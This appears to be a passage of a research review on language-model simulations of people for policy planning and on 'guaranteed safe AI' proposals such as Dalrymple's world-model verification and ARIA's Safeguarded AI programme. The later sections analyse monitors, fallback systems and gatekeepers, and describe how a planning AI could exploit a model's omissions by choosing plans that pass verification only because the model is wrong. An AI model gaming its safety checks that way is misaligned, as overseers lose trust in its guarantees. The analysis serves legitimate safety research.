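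- **Ideological bias.** Twins trusted other people more than their humans did, and were more accepting of hiring algorithms and targeted advertising.
- **Hyper-rationality.** They tended to have perfect knowledge on factual questions and to choose more strategically than people do.

The researchers had not registered these analyses in advance, so the list is more tentative than the correlation.

Park and colleagues found several of these distortions much reduced in their own twins, though hyper-rationality did not improve. Twins built from interviews and survey answers agreed with the person they simulated 73 percent of the time and with a generic simulation 64 percent of the time, which reverses Peng and colleagues' finding on individuation.

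The newer model and the choice of questions may each explain part of the difference. Park and colleagues' interviews contained the answers to about one in ten of their survey questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. Peng and colleagues deliberately included unfamiliar topics. A planner's questions about a new policy would probably be more like Peng and colleagues' questions.

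The twins' low correlations are also partly due to the difficulty of predicting individual answers. When Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on 650 people's answers to the very question it had to predict, its correlation stayed below 0.29. Similarly, Li and colleagues' household simulator predicted 74.6 percent of people's recorded financial answers, only slightly more than the 71.8 percent scored by giving the most common answer to each question. GPT-6 Astra, without special training, scored about 69 percent on part of the test.

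### Averages and missing variation

A government may not need the right answer for each citizen if the totals are right. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that runs on a laptop and doesn't need interviews. Its error is the share of simulated people who would have to change their answer to match the real distribution. On questions held out from familiar surveys, the error was 4.5 percent, compared with 5.1 for a statistical model based on demographics and 5.6 for using the national figure. On new questions, the system's error was 4.7 percent, compared with 3.3 for Claude Opus 5.5 when given a few examples.

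These errors are small enough for many purposes, but the comparison with the national figure suggests that much of the accuracy is easy to get. Peng and colleagues' results were much worse. Their twins missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which the researchers calculated is about as accurate as surveying ten people.

When a decision depends on people at the extremes, a simulation must get the variation among people right as well as the average. In Park and colleagues' study, the standard deviation of the twins' answers was 70 percent of the human figure when the twins had only demographics, and 87 percent when they had the most information. Suppose the highest fare that riders in the bus town would accept averages 6, with a standard deviation of 1. A fare of 5 would then drive away 16 percent of riders. Simulated riders with the same average but 70 percent of the standard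 deviation would lead the office to expect a loss of 8 percent.

### Predicting the effect of an intervention

The most favourable evidence on interventions comes from survey experiments, in which researchers show different texts to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers. In the 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 such experiments on representative American samples. They had GPT-4 simulate the participants' answers under each condition and took the difference between the averages as the predicted effect. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

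The version published in Nature, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It again reports a strong correlation, but the simulated effects were too large. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who reviewed the paper for a general audience, puts them at about twice the real ones. In 15 megastudies, which each test many interventions side by side, the correlations were lower but still comparable to those of pooled expert predictions.

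Exaggerating an effect matters little when a council is choosing the better of two leaflets, but it can mislead a council that is deciding whether to print a leaflet at all. Suppose a vaccination campaign costs £5 million and each extra percentage point of vaccination is worth £1 million. If the simulated effect is 8 points and the real effect is 4, the campaign appears to gain £3 million but actually loses £1 million.

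Halving every simulated effect would correct the exaggeration only if it were constant. In five published experiments that Park and colleagues repeated, demographic twins overstated the effects by a median factor of 8.2, and the twins with the most information by 4.9. This is partly because Park and colleagues divided each effect by the standard deviation of the answers, and the twins' answers vary too little. In one experiment, the people showed practically no effect, but the demographic twins showed a clear positive effect and the twins with survey answers showed a clear negative one.

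In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) tested whether language models that give realistic answers also estimate treatment effects accurately. They simulated 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment on 11 ways of encouraging people to act on climate change. The language models' errors on individual answers were only 7 percent larger than those of two standard statistical models, but their errors in estimating the effects were 2.1 times as large. Across countries, the two kinds of error were almost unrelated.

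Li and Ji then chose between prompts using only data from people who had not received any intervention, as a planner would have to. A prompt containing examples of similar respondents produced the most realistic answers in all three models, but it made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine cases. Asking the models to reason through a psychological theory made the estimates more accurate in eight of nine cases, but a planner checking for realism would not reliably have picked that prompt.

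One reason is that the simulated people's actions matched their beliefs more closely than real people's did. Among real participants, the correlation between believing in climate change and acting on it was 0.11. In the simulations it was 0.39 with the basic prompt and up to 0.75 with the other prompts. A government that relied on these simulations could easily mistake a change of opinion for a change of behaviour. Li and Ji used small, older models, so the errors of current models may be smaller, but those models would still need testing on effects as well as answers.

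The household simulator gives a more extreme example. Li, Wang and colleagues tested several versions of it on 1,060 Chinese households around the income tax cut of October 2018, which in their simulation was worth an average of 221 yuan per household by the end of the year. The version with the smallest error on annual spending was only 2 percent better than assuming that nothing changed, and two-thirds of each forecast came directly from earlier spending. In that version, the tax cut lowered household spending by 904 yuan, while in another it raised spending by 503 yuan. The true response is unknown, but either figure would be little use to a finance ministry.

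Changing the language of the prompts can also change the result, even though it should not matter. In a smaller test of the purchase decision, raising the purchase and the credit limit by half increased average spending by 17,148 yuan when the prompts were in English and by 1,194 yuan when they were in Chinese. Translating a questionnaire would not make the increase about 14 times as large among real households. The difference may arise because the model was built on an English-language model, but a planner who tested only one language would not have discovered it.

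### Memorised results and real forecasts

A language model may have read about the experiment whose results it is supposed to predict. Researchers call this *leakage*, and it makes a test of prediction partly a test of memory. Peng and colleagues found signs of it when they tested for the default effect, people's tendency to keep whatever option they already have. Their twins showed a strong default effect in a classic version of the experiment but none in a new version. The classic version alone would have suggested that the twins share this human tendency.

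Leakage makes simulations look most accurate when the results are already in the model's training data, but a planner needs them most for new policies, which have no published results. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78 percent accuracy on 276 field experiments from well-known economics papers, with lower accuracy on subjects such as ethnicity and social norms. Many of those papers may have been in the models' training data. Ashokkumar and colleagues' result is stronger in this respect, because the correlation stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended.

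*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) is the best test so far, although it doesn't simulate people. Vivalt gave models the registered plans of economic studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked them to predict the effects. The results came out in 2026, after each model's training data ended, and the models could not search the web. On 862 effects from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect found in the other papers. Its squared error was a little over half that of always predicting zero. The models' 80 percent ranges contained roughly 80 percent of the measured effects, so the ranges gave a fair idea of which forecasts to trust.

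This is encouraging for planners who have no trial to consult. It is unclear, however, whether simulating people improves on asking the same model for the effect directly. Vivalt did not compare the two methods on the same experiments. The test of *Augur*, which added simulated reactions to forecasts of past decisions, suggests that the gain from simulation may often be small.

These forecasts were blind, but Vivalt apparently made them after the results were out. Public forecasts made before an event are much rarer. Huxiu notes that Aaru made one for the 2024 US election and got it wrong. A single forecast of a close election, whether right or wrong, is weak evidence about a method. Customers could judge a company much better if it published a hundred forecasts in advance.

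### Simulated societies

The evidence is weakest for agents that interact. In the Smallville study, 100 people judged how believable the agents' answers to interview questions were. That is a reasonable test for video game characters, but a town of believable agents can still behave unlike any real town.

*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies of interacting language-model agents. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as asking people whether the behaviour looked realistic. Some asked another language model to judge, although such models tend to favour their own output. About half of the studies made some objective comparison with outside evidence, but they often compared the wrong thing. For example, checking whether posts read like human ones does little to validate a simulation of how a platform's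 algorithm spreads them.

Other studies checked for well-known social patterns, such as most people having fewer friends than their friends do. Leakage is a serious problem here too, because the models' training data probably describes those patterns. When researchers did compare agents with people, they sometimes found large differences. One study of a simulated Reddit found that early likes and dislikes swayed the agents more than they sway real users. The same error turned 6 converts into 15 in the congestion charge example.

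Most of the 35 studies also reported a single run, although the same prompt can produce different outputs. Cost is one reason. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that 100 agents with 10 interactions each per step, over 100 steps, cost $5 per run with the cheapest OpenAI model of June 2025 and $100 with a better one. Trying ten values of each of two settings, ten times each, takes 1,000 runs, or $5,000 and $100,000. (The review puts the second figure at half a million, which seems to be a slip.)

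An experiment by the company Emergence AI shows how much the choice of model can matter. According to Huxiu, the company created five worlds of ten agents each. Four ran on a single model each (Claude, GPT, Gemini or Grok), and the fifth ran on a mixture. Some worlds fell into chaos or slowly collapsed because the agents didn't cooperate enough, while others developed a fairly stable government. Because there was only one world of each kind, chance may explain some of the differences. But a planner who had tested a policy with only one of these models might have attributed the collapse or stability to the policy.

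### Replacing surveys or improving them

Larooij and Törnberg propose, as a minimum standard, that a simulation be tested on the mechanism or outcome it is meant to inform, using data from real people, and that the result hold over repeated runs. Few of the studies they reviewed would meet this standard. Peng and colleagues have published their data so that others can test new twins on the same questions, and Park and colleagues offer eight measures of distortion as common benchmarks. Those benchmarks would make it easier to compare methods, but most concern answers rather than the effects of interventions, and none covers a society over time.

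The defenders accept many of the criticisms. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports that GPT-4's predictions correlated poorly with the results of field experiments and with differences in how an intervention affects groups such as men and women. Co-author Jacy Anthis still thought another year of work could bring substantial improvements, according to Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico*. That has partly come true. Park and colleagues' richer twins are clearly better than demographic ones, and GPT-6 Astra's squared error on the same 862 effects was 29 percent lower than GPT-5.1's. Results on the economic games have not improved in the same way.

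Bickley would use simulated respondents to generate ideas and to pilot studies, but not as a substitute for asking real people. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4's predictions combined with human forecasts were more accurate than either alone. They also showed that GPT-4 could help identify which social media posts were most likely to put people off COVID-19 vaccines, so a tool for testing public health messages can also help someone choose the most harmful posts.

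A more precise proposal comes from van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, who study how to use simulated answers to sharpen human experiments. The basic idea also works for a survey. Suppose a council asks 200 of its 10,000 residents about a plan, and 61 percent support it. The twins of those 200 put support at 66 percent, and the twins of all 10,000 put it at 68. The 200 were therefore probably a little less favourable than the town as a whole, so the council adjusts its figure:

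estimate = 61 + w × (68 − 66)

If the twins are always 5 points too enthusiastic, the error cancels because it is in both 66 and 68. The weight w depends on how closely the twins' answers track those of their humans. If the two sets of answers vary equally and have a correlation of 0.2, the best weight is about 0.2 and the estimate is 61.4 percent.

The benefit depends on the same correlation r, since the variance of the estimate falls by a fraction of about r². At 0.2, the 200 real answers give as precise an estimate as about 208 would without the twins. At 0.6, they match a little over 310, which could save a council a significant amount of money. But the twins of all 10,000 residents would have to be cheap. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and first surveys, and at that price the council would do better to survey more people.

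## Safety guarantees that rest on a model of the world

Simulated voters, epidemics and economies give planners estimates whose errors nobody knows exactly. Some researchers think a powerful AI system should have to meet a higher standard before it acts. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), the software engineer David Dalrymple proposed that people and AI programs build a model of the world that human experts can understand. Other AI programs would search for plans in the model, and a plan would go ahead only with a proof that it meets agreed safety conditions there. Dalrymple hoped that such a system could help end a period of acute danger from AI without causing a catastrophe. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues extended the idea to a family of methods with the same three parts: a model, safety conditions and a proof.

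### What a proof establishes

The *world model* is a mathematical description of what would happen if the AI took a given action. It works like a simulator, but its rules must be explicit enough for a program to analyze. The *safety specification* defines which outcomes are acceptable, for example "the chance of a blackout this winter is at most 1 percent". The *verifier* is a program that checks whether a plan meets the specification in the world model and produces evidence that people can check.

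A planner that maximises a score always has a reason to keep searching for a better plan, which encourages model exploitation. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a plan can satisfy completely, so that the AI gains nothing by optimising further.

A proof is attractive because it covers every case in the model, while rollouts cover only the cases they simulate. Finding a proof may take a very capable AI, but nobody has to trust that AI, because a short program that people can inspect is enough to check the proof.

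Testing also depends on assumptions that are easy to overlook. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without help from its test driver. The car probably fails less than once in a million miles as long as conditions stay the same, but human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them. A world model has to state its assumptions about other drivers, so a regulator can dispute them.

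The proof is still only about the model. It doesn't show that the world follows the model's rules, that the specification includes everything people care about, or that the computer will carry out the plan as written.

### The chance that the model leaves something out

Suppose an AI system runs an island's power stations for the winter. According to the world model, the island's electric cars never draw more than 10 megawatts at once, and there is a 99 percent chance that all other demand stays below 80 megawatts until spring. The AI plans to keep 90 megawatts of capacity running and to cut the price of electricity whenever the wind is strong. The verifier proves that the chance of a blackout is at most 1 percent.

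The model leaves out how car owners react to the price cuts, which is a structural error. If many owners set their cars to charge in the cheap hours, the cars may draw far more than 10 megawatts.

Let q be the chance that the model omits a mechanism that matters to the plan. If it omits nothing important, the chance of a blackout is at most 1 percent. If it does omit something, the proof sets no limit at all, so the bound has to allow for a certain blackout:

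chance of a blackout ≤ (1 − q) × 1% + q × 100%

| Chance of an important omission (q) | Overall bound with a proof of 1% | Overall bound with a proof of 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 1.99% | 1.01% |
| 5% | 5.95% | 5.01% |
| 20% | 20.8% | 20.01% |

When q is 5 percent, making the proof's own bound a hundred times stricter lowers the overall bound by less than one percentage point. The overall bound is pessimistic because it assumes that every omission causes a blackout. If omissions caused one at most half the time, the bound would be 3.45 percent instead of 5.95 percent, but the one-half figure would also have to come from outside the proof.

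No proof inside the model can establish q. The theorem about the island is valid whether or not real drivers respond to prices, just as the addition on a restaurant bill can be correct when a dish has been left off. The modellers could include a 5 percent chance that something is missing from the model, and the verifier would take it into account, but the 5 percent would be their own assumption.

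Evidence about q has to come from experience, such as how often similar models have missed something serious. That experience is discouraging for an epidemic plan, since the typical model in the US scenario hub gave far too narrow ranges.

Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar calculation in a footnote. If a plan provably meets its specification for n steps, and the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, then people should give the plan a probability of success of at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 1 percent a day, that lower bound is only about 40 percent for a 90-day winter. Raising it to 95 percent would require a model that is wrong on no more than about one day in 1,750. The footnote bases ε on what "we have reason to believe" about the model, so ε too comes from outside the proof.

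The search for a plan can also raise q. Suppose 1,000 plans pass the verifier, and 50 of them pass only because the model ignores drivers' reactions. A plan picked at random has a 5 percent chance of being one of the 50. But those 50 may well include the cheapest plan, because they keep less capacity running. If so, an AI that picks the cheapest passing plan will always choose one of them. This is another case of model exploitation, which a proof doesn't prevent.

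### Cautious models and what they forbid

One answer is to replace the single model with a set of models and require the plan to pass in all of them. Modellers can use probabilities where they have good data, as they might for the weather, and a range without probabilities where they don't. For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a world model that lists the ways a person might act without assigning probabilities to them. The verifier would then check the plan against every one. Robust control treats uncertainty about the economy similarly. In davidad's 2022 version, a simulator would also give the planner "pessimized rollouts", which show how its current plan could fail under models in the set.

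On the island, the cars would draw 40 megawatts if they all charged at once, and the power stations can supply at most 110.

| Share of cars that may charge at once | Capacity needed for a 1% bound | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to a quarter | 90 MW | The AI's plan passes |
| Up to half | 100 MW | Passes with 10 MW more running |
| Any share | 120 MW | No plan passes |

If half the cars do charge together, the second row prevents blackouts that the first would have allowed, but the island uses more fuel. The third row is so cautious that it rules out every way of running the island's power stations, including the current one.

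To avoid that, the specification could count only the harm that the AI adds. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), a proposal for a British research programme, suggests limiting the chance that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Blackouts that would have happened anyway would then not count against the AI's plan. But the verifier would need a model of what happens when the AI does nothing, and most simulators in economics and public health have never been tested on comparisons between two courses of action.

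A commenter on the 2022 post thought that most of the difficulty lay in choosing the set, because it has to be wide enough to include the harm a dangerous plan would do, yet narrow enough that some useful plans still pass. The commenter reasoned that if such a set is possible, there should be a small example of it working, and Dalrymple reportedly agreed.

Using a set of models lowers q only if at least one of them is close to the truth. If nobody on the island thought about drivers' reactions, every model in the set would leave them out. Likewise, the thousands of simulated futures for the Colorado River all came from one simulator and shared its omissions.

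Sometimes it is easier to change a system to fit the model's assumptions than to improve the model. The island could fit its chargers with a device that never lets more than half of them run together. The second row would then be safe to use, provided the device works. Engineers routinely constrain systems this way, which is one reason why proofs are more practical for aircraft controls than for economies, where a government can't install a device to limit what people do.

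### Monitoring and a fallback

A model can also fail while a plan is running, and measurements sometimes reveal the failure. If the meters show the island's cars drawing 18 megawatts when the model's maximum was 10, the model is wrong and the proof no longer applies. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a monitor that watches for such observations and hands control to a simpler backup system. The backup must be able to reach a safe state, because switching off a controller can itself be dangerous, as it would be in a moving car. Under the 2024 programme plan, the backup gives up some performance for a stronger guarantee over a wider range of conditions. On the island, the backup might run every power station and keep the price fixed.

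Suppose q is 5 percent, and the monitor catches four out of five omissions before they do any harm. If the backup never fails, the bound on the chance of a blackout falls from 5.95 to 1.95 percent. For a system with good sensors, a monitor and backup may be cheaper than a more detailed model. But the four-in-five catch rate is another number that doesn't come from the proof, and people will probably overestimate it, since they can only test the monitor on failures they have thought of.

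The method suits a power grid much better than a tax reform. A grid operator sees a rise in demand within seconds and can start another generator. A finance ministry may wait a year for the tax records, and by then some firms may have moved abroad. Restoring the old tax might not bring them back.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest letting the AI act only for a limited time, after which it needs a new proof to continue. A shorter period makes the proof easier and gives the model's omissions less time to do damage, but it helps little with decisions whose effects outlast the period, such as building a dam.

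### Can anyone build a good enough model?

The most common objection is that the world model would be far harder to build than the proposal implies. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the program had no internal bugs, but the tool did not model the descent or the hardware. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 percent.

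Biology would be harder to simulate. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is dangerous would require simulating several years in a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in a single, unusually simple cell. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whom Dalrymple and colleagues thank for feedback on their paper, says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proposals require "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

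Supporters reply that a coarse model is enough if it is cautious. One commenter on Dickson's post argued that nobody needs to simulate a body to build a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. That is a fair answer for pathogens on a list, but the 2024 paper also describes a more ambitious screening system, based on a model of how molecular structure relates to disease, and Dickson's objection applies to that system. A synthesiser could avoid the need to model the biology by refusing every unfamiliar sequence, but then it would be useless for much of medical research. Another supporter of formal methods, replying to Dickson, accepted most of the specific criticisms but expected AI to become much better at mathematics. That should help more with finding proofs than with finding out what the model has left out.

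Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the objection more generally. They argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. I don't find this convincing, because an attacker needs to understand only one route to success, while a verifier has to rule out all of them. An AI's internal model might also be accurate but impossible for people to check. Their stronger answer is that every method of making AI safe relies on some assumptions about the world, and it is better to have them written down where people can argue with them.

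The 2022 post listed the hypotheses on which the plan depends, including that people can build a sufficiently accurate model and that verifiers can check plans against it. It predicted that if any hypothesis was wrong, people would find out before anyone used the system. That is plausible for the verifier, since people would notice if it never finished a proof. But if the model omitted something, the proof would go through as usual, so people might not notice the problem before using the system.

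### ARIA's change of direction

In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began a programme called Safeguarded AI, directed by Dalrymple and now backed by £59 million. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check another AI's actions against a world model. By the end of the programme, ARIA wanted to show that a system with quantitative guarantees could outperform existing methods in at least one narrow field, on a task worth billions of pounds. The candidates included balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains and improving clinical trials.

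Dalrymple's criteria for the first applications were sensible. Scientists should already broadly agree on how the system works, the necessary measurements should be available, and small errors in the starting state should not cause large errors in the predictions. A national economy would fail at least the first criterion. The plan also listed modelling epidemics under different interventions as a possible application. That is harder to reconcile with the criteria, given how poorly modellers could predict people's behaviour during COVID-19.

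The programme changed course in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that each leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. ARIA had set aside £18 million for a team to train AI for the gatekeeper system, but Dalrymple now expected AI to gain many of the necessary abilities without ARIA's help. ARIA cancelled that part shortly before applications closed and expanded its work on general tools for writing models and checking proofs. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

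According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA then dropped the planned second round of physical applications and chose eight cybersecurity projects, which share £22 million. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director. Ammann writes in the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that the programme also changed because an international agreement to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time. The programme would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient.

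Cybersecurity is a much easier place to start because a program's code is already a set of exact rules. Unlike an economist studying how firms set prices, the modeller doesn't have to discover the rules. Verified software components have already held up against sustained attacks by expert testers in an American military research programme, which used real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But the guarantee wouldn't cover every attack, because ARIA's call for cybersecurity projects excludes those that trick staff, exploit badly configured systems, compromise suppliers or use information that the hardware physically leaks.

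Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to energy, transport and medical devices, where a planning program's advice could come with guarantees "relative to a formal model". For subjects such as epidemiology and macroeconomics, Ammann suggests that verifiers may have to check models for *consistency* instead of correctness. They could find that households in a model receive more in wages than employers pay, or that one part of the model assumes an interest rate of 3 percent and another assumes 5 percent. Such mistakes are worth catching, particularly in large models built by several teams. But all three models of the bus town would pass this check, including the one in which higher fares attract riders.

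The energy and supply-chain projects from the original plan have produced some useful groundwork. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* project studies how AI could coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries. It uses a kind of AI in which many programs learn together by trial and error. Grid operators have been reluctant to use this kind of AI because it comes without safety guarantees. In 2026 the team published a method for coordinating large numbers of devices within the network's limits, and a study of AI data centres that adjust their power use to help keep the grid's frequency stable. In the project's summary, the team describes both as advances in control but doesn't report a proved bound on the risk of failure for either.

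The supply-chain team interviewed more than 80 people who work in medicine distribution, built a library of mathematical models, and identified the most promising uses for AI. It is now working with companies to build and test products. ARIA's account of the project includes no figures for money saved or medicines delivered. The first-round projects will run to their scheduled end, and ARIA is considering extensions for a few teams.
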